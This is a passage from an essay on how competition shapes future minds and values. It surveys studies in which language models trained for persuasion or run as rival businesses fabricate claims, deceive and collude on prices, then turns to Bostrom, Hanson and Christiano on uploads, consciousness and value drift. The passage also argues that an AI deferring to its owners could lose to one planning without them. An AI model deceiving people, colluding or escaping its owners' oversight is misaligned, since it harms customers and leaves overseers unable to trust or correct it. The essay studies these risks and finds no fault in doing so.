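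| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that faults increased in nine cases out of ten, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

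The paper's abstract makes some of these effects look more dramatic than they are. It reports a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which for Llama means about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. It pairs that rise with a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the one that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. The election figures come from two different models. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is harder to dismiss because the rate nearly tripled.

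The simulated audience is a more serious weakness. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, the trained models again won more contests, and populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, so the gains in appeal carried over to people. The test did not measure whether people would still prefer a seller after discovering that the watch case was plastic. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims.

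The experiment also covers only part of a competitive trap, because the models learned from an audience's choice between two drafts and no rival firm responded to them. If both sellers in a market trained their models this way, neither would have an advantage over the other, and customers would read more false claims from both. El and Zou did not observe this outcome, though it is a plausible extension of their result.

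Later experiments suggest that dishonesty grows when nothing penalises it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historical criminal court. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince another model acting as the juror, with no defence lawyer to object. One model, rewarded almost entirely for changing the juror's mind, went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six when the juror was hard to persuade.

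Yet honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish them from lies. Wei and colleagues got a better balance of persuasiveness and honesty by combining guidance on honest persuasion, examples of it and penalties for misconduct than by using any of these alone. A smaller effect appears in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), where training towards business goals raised the rate of deception from 21 percent to between 23 and 25 percent. Training towards honesty lowered it to 17 or 18 percent.

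*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which thirteen leading models ran competing vending machine businesses for a year, usually four to a market. Nobody trained them for this contest or told them to deceive. The researchers classed 12.6 percent of the 2,583 emails between competitors as misconduct, mostly false statements of fact. A business was more likely to send such an email when it was low on stock or had recently received one from the same rival. Misconduct became less common as the year went on, which does not fit a steady slide to the bottom.

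In the flagged cases where the researchers could examine the models' reasoning, only 15 percent showed a dishonest intention, so many of the false statements may have been mistakes. Average profit was $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 when the same models ran a business without them. The lower profit is weak evidence of a trap, because customers often benefit when competition reduces sellers' profits.

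### Why an agreement should help, and why it may fail

The fish farmers would all be better off if they agreed to a fine of $300 a month for running without a filter. A lone polluter would then earn $699 a month, $1 less than he would earn with his filter on. A company that owned all the farms would not need the fine, because each filter would cost it $300 a month and save it $1,000 across the lake. Economists therefore often read such stories as an argument for clearer property rights. Farmers who want money have a good reason to accept the fine, whereas a power-maximizer would refuse any agreement to slow its own growth.

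The farms can profit from a pact even if some refuse to sign. If 600 farms run filters and 400 do not, each member of the pact earns $300 and each outsider earns $600. The members will resent this, but without the pact they would earn nothing. Members make a profit as soon as more than 300 farms have joined.

The same figures show why the pact may never begin. Every farmer would rather stay out while others join, and if too many wait, there is no pact. Farmers who expect to deal with one another for years have more reason to cooperate than strangers do. They also need a way to check that others are complying, which is easy when the violation is a dirty outlet pipe but hard when it is a hidden weapon or a false promise made privately to one customer.

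Real competitors also differ from one another, unlike Alexander's identical farms. A farm beside the lake's outflow may suffer little from pollution and demand payment before it buys a filter. In an arms race, the stronger side may want to freeze both arsenals at their present size, while the weaker side wants to catch up first. A state that expects to win outright may not want any agreement. The race is then no longer negative-sum competition in the strict sense, because one participant expects to do better from it than from any agreement on offer.

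Competitors outside the agreement are a threat only when they escape the damage from their own waste. If farmers on a neighbouring lake refuse to filter and the waste stays in their lake, they ruin their own earnings and are no threat. But if a river carries the waste out to sea, they save $300 a month and can sell their fish more cheaply. Farmers on the first lake would then need an agreement with those on the second, and then with those on lakes further away, which is why some of these problems need treaties or global institutions.

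Sometimes competition harms people who are not competing. If every seller exaggerates, each may keep its old share of the market while the deception harms customers. The sellers would have little reason to agree to stop, and they may prefer agreements that make matters worse. About a fifth of the bad emails that Li and colleagues found involved collusion, and in one, a model proposed that rival vending machines all charge $3 for water. Competition law forbids price fixing with good reason, since an agreement that every competitor welcomes can still harm everyone else.

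A company that controls access to a technology can sometimes prevent a harmful use without any agreement among its customers. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media. Such barriers also don't apply to models that people can download and train themselves, like the two in the main experiment.

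An agreement can also come too late. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that whether our descendants plunder space or settle it with restraint depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Colonists who want to build something at their destinations could divide up the stars before anyone leaves. After a thousand generations of racing, the people at the front may want only to reach the next star, so an agreement to slow down would offer them nothing.

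## Whether consciousness and enjoyment would survive

Colonists who only want to reach the next star may still feel something when they get there. In "Mindless Outsourcers", the more extreme of Bostrom's two scenarios, competition also eliminates the capacity to feel.

The scenario begins with uploads, the software minds that could double their numbers in days. As neuroscience advances, engineers learn to separate one mental function, or module, from the rest of an upload and connect it to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An upload that does its own accounts then has a reason to rent an arithmetic module instead. Next it rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its money and personal life. Some uploads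 would rather do all this themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

Suppose an upload who translates contracts pays $100 a month for the computing that runs her whole mind, and rented modules can do the same work for $60. Competition brings the price of a month's translation down to $60, so she loses $40 every month that she keeps her mind whole. She can cover the loss from savings, as she might pay for a hobby, but if she lives on her wages, she must replace parts of her mind with modules or stop running.

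The systems that survive unregulated competition may be more intelligent than any person. Bostrom imagines single modules, vast colonies of modules, and minds as complex as ours but organized differently. He compares the colonies to corporations and states, which most people do not think are themselves conscious, even though their members are. If nothing in a society of such systems is conscious, he says, it is in a sense "uninhabited".

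The scenario depends on the premise that human-like minds stop being the most efficient arrangement once the limits of the brain no longer apply. Each person has to carry a full set of skills because a brain cannot copy a skill such as arithmetic into another brain, as software could. Bostrom offers the premise only as a possibility and describes how it could be false. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might need an executive module made to fit them, in which case the efficient unit would be roughly a whole mind.

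Economists have studied a similar question about firms. Bostrom refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms do some work themselves because using outside suppliers has costs, such as finding them and agreeing terms. Cheaper communication has led firms to contract out a good deal of work without dissolving them into networks of freelancers. Similar costs might keep minds whole. But modules would be easier to buy than most services, because a buyer who had tested one copy would know how every other copy performed.

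Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that consciousness disappears. People who use calculators outsource their arithmetic and still feel as much as they did before. Outsourcing would end a mind's experience only if it extended to whatever that experience depends on. In *Superintelligence* (2014), excerpted online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), Bostrom adds that engineers might also build artificial minds from scratch that never resembled a brain. This does not show that consciousness would disappear either, because a mind with an unfamiliar design may or may not be conscious.

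### Could an equally capable mind be empty?

Carlsmith suggests that consciousness might come with any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself and that models both itself and the world, though he stresses that the question is open. Competitors need such models to negotiate a contract, for example, because they must predict what they will be able to deliver next year and what their rivals expect them to do. If consciousness comes with that ability, no firm can save money by removing consciousness while keeping the ability.

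Whether it does come with that ability depends on what consciousness requires, and theories differ widely. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort the theories by the level of description at which they locate consciousness. The five levels are a system's behaviour, the computations behind the behaviour, the causal structure of its parts, its organisation as a living thing, and its dealings with its surroundings. Two systems can be alike at one level and differ at a deeper one. The answer for Bostrom's uploads therefore changes with the level that matters:

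| What consciousness depends on | Could a system that behaves identically lack it? | When uploads might lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | No | Never, if their behaviour stays the same |
| Computation | Yes, if it gets the same results by another method | When modules with other methods replace their own |
| Causal structure | Yes, even if it passes through matching states | Possibly at uploading |
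| A living body, or its dealings with its surroundings | Yes | Probably at uploading |

Global workspace theory, a prominent theory at the level of computation, describes a mind as many specialised processes that compete to put information into a shared "workspace", which broadcasts it to the rest. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a pure version of the theory, on which any system that works this way is conscious, whatever it is made of. If the Mindless Outsourcers' rented modules competed for a common channel, and every module received whatever the winner sent, the colony would have a workspace and might be conscious even if none of the original uploads had survived. If the modules only exchanged finished answers, each under a separate contract, there would be no workspace. Even somebody certain of the theory would therefore need to know how the modules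 communicated to say whether the outsourcers would be mindless.

According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends instead on how a system's parts affect one another, which the theory measures with a quantity called Φ (phi). *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates this with three small networks that, given the same inputs, step through the same cycle of eight overall states and produce the same output, but differ in their Φ structure. A customer who saw only the output would have no reason to pay more for one of them. Some supporters of the theory conclude that digital systems cannot be conscious.

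If they are right, Bostrom's uploads were never conscious and had no experience to lose by outsourcing. Competition could still have eliminated consciousness, but earlier, when uploads displaced biological workers. The gradual loss that Bostrom describes can occur only if uploads have what consciousness requires and their cheaper successors lack it.

It is not always clear whether a theory of consciousness requires a certain algorithm or a certain physical arrangement. According to recurrent processing theory, for example, consciousness requires signals that feed back to earlier stages of processing. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that a program might satisfy this theory if the feedback can be a step in an algorithm, but not if it requires a specific physical arrangement. The paper also asks what behaviour could show that a lookup table, a list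 of inputs and the right output for each, has a global workspace.

A lookup table is an example of capability without a mind, but the fact that such a system is possible proves little about what competition would produce. A table with a reply to every sequence of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would need 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no business could run one. Competition favours cheap ways of doing a job, and these may have the features on which consciousness depends.

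Chandaria and colleagues partly support this idea. They think that consciousness and intelligence can in principle occur separately, but that the features which theories treat as signs of consciousness closely overlap with those that general intelligence needs. They call this the most speculative part of their work and acknowledge that it is highly contested. Any overlap may also be temporary, because engineers who discovered which parts of a design were useful could keep those and drop the rest.

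Arguments from efficiency cannot settle whether consciousness and enjoyment would survive, because they concern only what a system does and the resources it uses. They can show that one mechanism will replace another that uses more resources to do the same job. Showing that experience would disappear with the old mechanism also requires knowing what experience depends on and what the most efficient capable mind would look like, and nobody knows either.

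Chandaria and colleagues show how much the answer depends on starting assumptions. Their model combines evidence about a system with a degree of confidence in each of the five levels. For current language models, it gives a probability of consciousness anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which level one thinks matters. They warn that these figures illustrate how sensitive the model is and are not an established range. Since researchers disagree this much about systems they can examine today, they have little basis for confidence, in either direction, about minds that nobody has built.

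### Work without play

In Bostrom's second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers still have experiences, but they have lost play, love and art, which no longer help anyone to compete. The scenario therefore does not depend on any theory of consciousness. Bostrom suggests that the fittest way of life may be endless dull work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". This could happen without anyone taking minds apart, for example if employers who could copy workers chose to copy those who cared least about life outside work.

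Bostrom examines one reason for hope at length. People already did many "useless" things like dancing and telling jokes in the Ice Age, so the mismatch between old desires and modern conditions cannot explain them. A common explanation is costly signalling. A peacock's long tail is a burden that only a fit peacock can bear, so a peahen who likes long tails tends to get a fit mate. Similarly, making up a witty song at a feast is evidence of a quick mind and spare energy, which a dull or exhausted person would find hard to fake. If future minds also need to prove qualities that others cannot see, they may go on singing and joking even when songs and jokes produce nothing.

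Bostrom has three reasons for doubting that signalling will save these activities. First, many flamboyant displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads reproduce by copying themselves. Second, advanced minds may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on a customer's bank statements than on his Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might certify its abilities. Third, an extravagant display need not have any value in itself, and future displays may have none. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth.

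His point about mates seems the weakest, because people also show off to allies, employers and enemies, and uploads would have all of these. Inspection is a more serious threat, because it would remove the need to display to any audience that didn't also enjoy the song. Signalling would preserve a singer's experience only if she could not sing as well without it, because an audience can hear how well she sings but not whether she feels anything.

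In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extends the idea to happiness. People may be cheerful more often than their work requires because cheerfulness once showed others that they were healthy and had good prospects. If so, future minds might stay cheerful only as long as cheerfulness impressed others.

### Hanson's copied workers

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a fiercely competitive world whose workers, uploads called "ems" (short for emulations), are still recognisably human. By the time employers can choose among scans of a thousand people and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of an em's running costs. Most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. Ems work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start with the working day and end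 or retire when it is over.

Yet these ems fall in love, practise religions, tell stories and tease one another at work. They spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. But they show off less than we do, partly because they are poorer and partly because they know one another better, which fits Bostrom's doubts about signalling.

Hanson expects so much of human psychology to survive mainly because minds would be hard to redesign. Engineers could copy a brain's patterns of signals without understanding how the whole brain works. In *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a message to a mailing list, he compares the brain to tangled, decades-old financial software whose original source code nobody has. Even with dozens of such programs to study, a programmer would struggle to work out a general design for a new one. So he thinks ems are unlikely to lose any of the large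 human capacities completely, and more likely to lose some of their inclination for art, sex or parenting.

Alexander, who admired the book, thinks later editing would remove much more. In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he points out that drugs can already suppress sexual desire or improve concentration. An employer could apply the digital equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of an em's brain and restore a backup if anything went wrong. If the employer also controlled the brain's reward centres, the em might never want to think about anything except its task. Alexander is not sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious. He adds that researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies, which would greatly speed up brain science.

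Employers might not need to edit anyone. A critic at the economics website Econlib (2016) asked why they would not simply copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Even the first copies would then have much less of ordinary human psychology than Hanson describes.

In his blog post *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimates how useful our habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind is worse at its immediate task but better at noticing hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them. Such habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects competition to adapt them more often than it discards them. He added that Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote long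 essays in his spare time, was the kind of person an em economy would copy largely unchanged.

The reply is convincing about jobs that need judgment and colleagues. It is less convincing about spurs, temporary copies whose tasks often take about an hour. A copy that will not exist tomorrow has little use for friendships at work, although the person it came from may have needed many to become good at the job. The comparison with old software also gives more reason to expect human capacities to survive than the desire to use them. A desire could be weakened without understanding how it works, just as a listener can turn down a radio without knowing how it works. Hanson himself expects inclinations to weaken, and an em that could still love but never wanted to would have lost most of what matters.

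Hanson's argument also requires brain science to make little progress during the age of em. He expects that age to last only a year or two by the calendar, but a typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so it would experience one or two thousand years. There would also be a financial incentive for progress. A reader commented under Hanson's reply that somebody who found a way to run the same worker with 10 percent less processing power could license it to a whole industry for a share of the wages. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. His book gives good reasons to think that the first copied workers would have a good deal of ordinary psychology, but it does not show that their successors would keep it.

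### No experience, no joy, or suffering

A competitive economy might end up with workers who have no conscious experience, workers who are conscious but feel no enjoyment, or workers who suffer.

If the workers are not conscious, nothing that happens to them is good or bad for them. Bostrom thinks this could remove almost all value from the future, but at least no one would suffer in an economy of unconscious machines.

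Joyless workers would be conscious without enjoying anything. Bostrom suggests that pleasure and pain might both disappear because they may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial agent. Such an agent might instead act on an explicit ranking of possible outcomes. If it were still conscious, it might see colours and follow arguments but never be glad or sorry about anything. People disagree about whether such a life would have any value for whoever lived it.

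Suffering would be worse than the loss of consciousness or enjoyment, since it is bad in itself and not merely the absence of something better. Bostrom asks us to imagine running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles and no break until we die in 49 years. He does not predict this, but he argues that we do not know whether anxious or contented workers would be the most productive.

We cannot learn whether uploaded workers would enjoy their lives by imagining ourselves in their place. Surveys suggest that most people today are fairly happy, with an average rating of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified uploads. Owners could adjust the uploads' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs, and would choose whichever mood was most profitable. Bostrom allows that if this mood were joyful eagerness, the workers' lives could be close to paradise.

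Hanson is more hopeful than Bostrom. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he argued that poor ems need not feel hunger, cold or sickness, and could live in what we would consider luxury. Another participant answered that if comfort distracted ems from their work, indifferent ems would outcompete those who cared about it. Hanson replied that luxurious surroundings need not be distracting. But if employers found that anxious workers make fewer mistakes and therefore preferred them, comfortable surroundings would do little to help those workers.

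If consciousness comes with capability and selection cannot remove it, selection may not be able to remove suffering either. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who warns that conscious machines might be able to suffer and that copying them and running them at high speed could multiply the suffering enormously. In another post, the critic at Econlib expected the lives of ems to be "hard, if not hellish" if they were conscious, but doubted that simulations would be conscious.

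Bostrom would like future workers to be able to choose death if their lives became bad enough, and Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide. This would let some of them escape, but those who did would leave fewer copies than those who endured. After many rounds of copying, the remaining workers might almost never choose to die, even if their lives were miserable.

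## Whether agents with good values can copy the winning strategy

Art, love and care are at risk in a competition because they use resources that a rival could spend on growing. But an agent that foresees this can postpone the spending. The Patrons lost ground to the Misers by spending a tenth of their returns on music. They could instead have reinvested everything for five centuries, kept pace with the Misers, and then built more concert halls than they had given up by waiting.

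In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made this into a general reply to the common assumption that, without an extraordinary effort, the future will bring cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy. He thinks the assumption is mistaken because evolution does not favour selfishness as such. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first spends everything on happiness straight away, the second will take the universe. So the first will expand too, or join with others to stop its rival, and make people happy afterwards. Whatever an agent wants in the long run, it has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself.

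On this view, selection favours patience. Investors willing to wait end up wealthier. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, and may use their political influence to shape the next century rather than to win a vote today. Christiano expects that after a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people would be those who had cared from the start about what happened in a thousand years. Desires about one's own next few decades would lose their influence.

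History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, animals don't plan backwards from a distant goal. They act on drives such as hunger and lust, so evolution could make them multiply only through drives that led fairly directly to reproduction. Second, people can't pass on their values reliably. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation meant to last for centuries has to keep hiring staff from the general population, which slowly pulls its values back towards the average. Machines that reasoned from their goals, and whose makers could set those goals, would have neither limitation. Exact copying makes selection among software minds dangerous to human values, but it would also let people pass those values on unchanged.

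Christiano later called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy that an AI system with goals different from ours could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy. That strategy would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning power they can use for whatever they want.

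The name comes from a proof in the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never harms its owner. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could then put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's method. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method.

The proof works because both players want three in a row and have the same moves available. It shows only that the opponent has no sure win, so it doesn't give the first player a strategy to follow. Competitors in the real world differ in their aims and scruples, and one may not understand what the other is doing. Christiano wanted a premise he could use in arguments about safe AI. He didn't claim the assumption was true, and he listed many ways it could fail.

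### A theorem about patience

Economists have proved something close to the claim that selection favours patience. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that, under certain conditions, which traders survive in a market in the long run depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. Their tastes, including their taste for risk, make no difference.

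A conference draft from the same year, *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006), works through a simple case. The traders live for ever and receive some income in every period. Chance events, such as good and bad harvests, have the same probabilities each year. Markets are "complete", which means that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event. Total income never rises above some fixed limit. Each trader has a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which is the weight she gives to satisfaction next year compared with the same satisfaction now. Her chances of survival depend on an index:

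sᵢ = log βᵢ − I(ρᵢ)

Here I(ρᵢ) measures how far trader i's beliefs about the probabilities, ρᵢ, are from the true ones, ρ. It is the sum, over all possible events, of the true probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. It is zero if the beliefs are exactly right. If any other trader has a higher index, trader i's consumption almost certainly shrinks towards zero.

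To see why, suppose two traders both have correct beliefs, but one is less patient. The impatient trader keeps selling claims on future income so she can consume more now. Over the years, the value she places on an extra unit of consumption rises without limit relative to the value the patient trader places on it. Because total income is limited, this can happen only if she is left with almost nothing to consume. Her tastes affect how fast her consumption falls.

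Suppose the traders' discount factors are 0.98 and 0.99, and their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what they consume. The first trader then consumes 2 percent of her wealth each year, and the second consumes 1 percent. If they start with equal consumption, the first trader's share of total consumption falls from half to about 27 percent in 100 years and to less than 1 percent in 500. Her share falls because she voluntarily trades future consumption for consumption now.

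Inaccurate beliefs can cancel the advantage of patience. Suppose these traders bet every year on a fair coin:

| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 |
| 0.99 | 55% | −0.0151 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.0305 |

The patient trader beats her accurate rival if she thinks the coin comes up heads 55 percent of the time, but loses if she thinks it comes up heads 60 percent of the time. The market selects the trader with the best combination of patience and accuracy, who may hold a false belief.

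This supports Christiano on an important point. A trader who spends her income on music, another who spends his on paperclips, and a sadist all survive if they are equally patient and have correct beliefs.

However, the theorem assumes away most of what makes competition frightening. Its traders cannot steal one another's income, break contracts or multiply, and what they want never changes. Blume and Easley also found that the result fails where markets are incomplete, because tastes can then affect survival. Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can buy a claim on what happens in the year 3000. The result may also fail if total income grows too fast, and other economists have found that traders with mistaken beliefs can survive in that case.

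Every trader in the model wants wealth in order to consume it. The model includes no power-maximizers, which want growth for its own sake, so the theorem doesn't show whether a music lover could keep up with one.

Most people are also impatient by these standards. Christiano accepts that this might give a one-time advantage to AI systems that care more about the long term, but he thinks it would not change the basic dynamics. One critic replied that a one-time advantage could still mean losing most of the universe's potential value, especially if people would wish, after reflection, that they had cared more about the long term.

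### Racing with a purpose on board

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman had already applied the idea of postponed spending to Hanson's race to the stars. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. In Hanson's model, colonists who linger at a star fall behind, so the Eudaimonians race at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies they can reach and only then start to build.

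The disadvantage of this plan is that the Eudaimonians' probes must carry extra data to specify their purpose. A self-copying probe needs engines, fuel, a factory, protection against impacts, and software with vast libraries of astronomy and engineering. Shulman guesses that an instruction to create happy lives on arrival, or to obey later orders, might add a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. Collisions and uneven distances between stars would have far larger effects.

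The figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A slowdown of one part in a million would put the Eudaimonians 10,000 light years behind, about a tenth of the width of our galaxy.

Shulman argues that a tiny handicap need not be decisive, as it eventually would be in endless space, because the reachable part of space is limited. The universe is expanding, and galaxies more than some billions of light years away are receding too fast for any probe to catch. The competition therefore ends, and the strategy depends on this, because otherwise it would never be time to stop saving resources and start using them to live.

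Hanson, commenting on Shulman's argument, agreed that colonists who controlled much of the frontier could keep much of the final territory if they first competed as hard as everyone else, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is, fortunately, a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another reader objected that the plan also required goals that never mutate and settled stars that are easy to defend. If the stars were hard to defend, Locusts who had arrived at the same time and kept their weapons would easily defeat Eudaimonians who stopped to build.

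The hardest problem arises if wasting resources makes probes faster, as in Carlsmith's example of power-maximizers that burn galaxies for speed. The Eudaimonians can do the same, and Shulman expects them to, at least early on, when burning one star system might win them many others. They would then keep their share of the territory but ruin much of it, so they could match their rivals' growth and still lose most of what they wanted it for.

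The Eudaimonians need not lose everything by copying the Locusts' strategy. As the reachable universe fills up, burning one more star system wins less and less new territory, and nobody who wants to live somewhere has a reason to burn the last systems they reach. In a sphere evenly filled with galaxies, the outer tenth of the radius contains 27 percent of the volume. If the two sides burned everything closer to the center and divided this outer shell equally, the Eudaimonians would have about 14 percent of all the galaxies to live in. They would have had half if they had faced a rival willing to agree not to burn anything.

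Carlsmith admits that the example is a little unfair, because he picks the one opponent that enjoys the waste. It would be astonishing if no possible value system had an advantage over good values, and this opponent may never arise. But he also sees a steady pressure towards values like this opponent's. People and organisations often want something, such as money or territory, first as a means and later for its own sake, and those who do so may gain an edge.

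The damage that power-maximizers could do after the race depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. One participant in an online discussion of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 percent likely that whoever reached resources first could defend them with little effort, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances. He therefore estimated that taking no precautions against power-maximizers would lose about 20 percent of the value of the future.

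The same participant gave some reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. It might also be possible to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything in its path. If a small group could do this, copying its strategy would be useless, because having the same weapon would not protect anyone. Carlsmith is also wary of confident claims about hypothetical wars.

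### What a good agent would not or could not copy

Postponement works for things that one can buy later, such as concerts, but not for honesty. Suppose a mining company bribes officials to get licences. A rival that believes in honest dealing can copy the bribes and build a hospital with the profits, but it will still have acted dishonestly. After fifty years of bribery, it may also have no managers left who object to the practice.

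Carlsmith therefore thinks moral constraints are one way the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. The winning strategy might also produce what a good agent wants to prevent, for example if it requires billions of conscious workers who suffer. The assumption is more attractive to someone who judges actions only by their results, because such a person can weigh the harm of a lie or a cruel act against the good it achieves. Carlsmith points out that the assumption comes from a tradition that leans toward this view. Anyone who regards some acts as forbidden whatever the result is at a disadvantage when those acts would help them compete.

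It is unclear how often good values help an agent compete. Some people take comfort from the success of liberal societies, which suggests that freedom and prosperity go together. Carlsmith replies that a hundred years of evidence covers only a small sample of the possible political arrangements, especially those involving technology that nobody has used yet.

An agent that protects people also has to keep them alive, which its rival need not do. A civilisation that used the energy of whole stars would need only a small share of it for this, since all the energy people use today is about one twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output. But the people would still be a weakness, because a rival with no living bodies to protect could threaten to release a plague, and the protector could make no equivalent threat in return. Moving people out of reach or spreading them over many places would reduce this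 danger but not remove it.

People may also not understand the strategy they need to copy. The critic who objected to Christiano's view of long-term preferences also argued that an AI that defers to its owners will defer to their mistakes, and so lose to one that plans without its owners. If the owners can approve only plans they understand, the AI cannot use a strategy too subtle for them.

Christiano answered that the owners need not understand every step. They could want their AI to make them money and keep them in control of it, and other AI systems could help them judge its proposals. That seems reasonable if the owners can trust all these systems, but one of the main disputes is whether anyone can build an AI that reliably pursues its owners' wishes.

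Christiano also worries about people who never try to compete. The winning strategy is available to them, but it doesn't protect them unless they adopt it. Some may hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seems like a good idea at the time. Others may know how to build a trustworthy system but use their resources for something else.

### Successors who want something else

Saving for a distant future is pointless if those who inherit the savings want to spend them differently. An agent that cares about this must use time and resources to check that its successors share its aims, while an agent that is content with powerful successors, whatever their aims, can skip the checks. The risk of value drift may therefore give an advantage to agents that do not mind it.

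Suppose two founders each send out a colony, which sends out further colonies. The careless founder's colonies double in number every generation. The careful founder inspects each new colony for loyalty to his ideals, which slows him down, so his colonies multiply by only 1.9. After a hundred generations, his colonies make up about 0.6 percent of the total. The inspections reduce his influence just as music reduced the Patrons' influence.

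Some critics of Christiano's reply argue that such pressure could continue indefinitely. One gives this at least a 30 percent probability. He points out that people already give up opportunities for fear of changing. Some donate their money while young in case they later lose the desire to give, and some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. States have also lost control of colonies they founded, yet some of those colonies became very powerful and spread part of their founders' way of life. A state that refused to found any colony it could not control might have had less influence in the end.

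A founder can also check too little, however. If 1 percent of the careless founder's colonies abandon her outlook in each generation, the number that keep it still grows 1.98-fold per generation, faster than the careful founder's colonies. At 10 percent, it grows only 1.8-fold, slower than his. Selection should therefore favour an intermediate amount of checking, which depends on how much checks slow growth and how often unchecked successors abandon the founder's outlook.

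Error-correcting codes make exact copying easy, so Shulman's probes could carry the same instruction for billions of years. Improvements are much harder to check than copies. A colony that only copies itself exactly cannot adopt a better design, and a better design may behave in ways its makers did not foresee. Agents that adopt new designs without careful checking therefore have the largest advantage while technology is improving quickly. If technology eventually reached its limits, as Hanson's model assumes, nobody would need to redesign their successors, and exact copying would preserve a good aim as reliably as a bad one.

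Some people hope that engineers will keep an AI's goals in a separate component and leave that component unchanged while they improve everything else. Critics reply that today's AI systems are too disorderly for this, and that a component labelled "goals" might not determine what the system pursues. Bostrom suggests another safeguard, a safety pact. Before altering its own mind, an upload could appoint a copy of itself as overseer, with the power to reverse the change within a set period. The overseer could easily notice that the altered mind had lost its love of music, but it might have more trouble judging a mind much cleverer than its own that could explain why music no longer mattered.

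If drift does give an advantage, agents that preserve human values exactly are at a disadvantage, but so is every other agent with a fixed purpose, including one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips. The critic who gave the 30 percent figure expects fixed-purpose agents to lose to others whose values vary and change, rather like an alien species. He guesses that such a future would be worth about a tenth as much as one that people controlled.

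### Why secure property might not be enough

Bostrom has three reasons for doubting a simpler version of the hopeful reply, which is that eudaemonic agents in a free market might strike the right balance between growing richer and enjoying life. The argument is that people who value their hobbies and inner lives can pay for them themselves, and that no government today taxes investment to make sure people consume enough.

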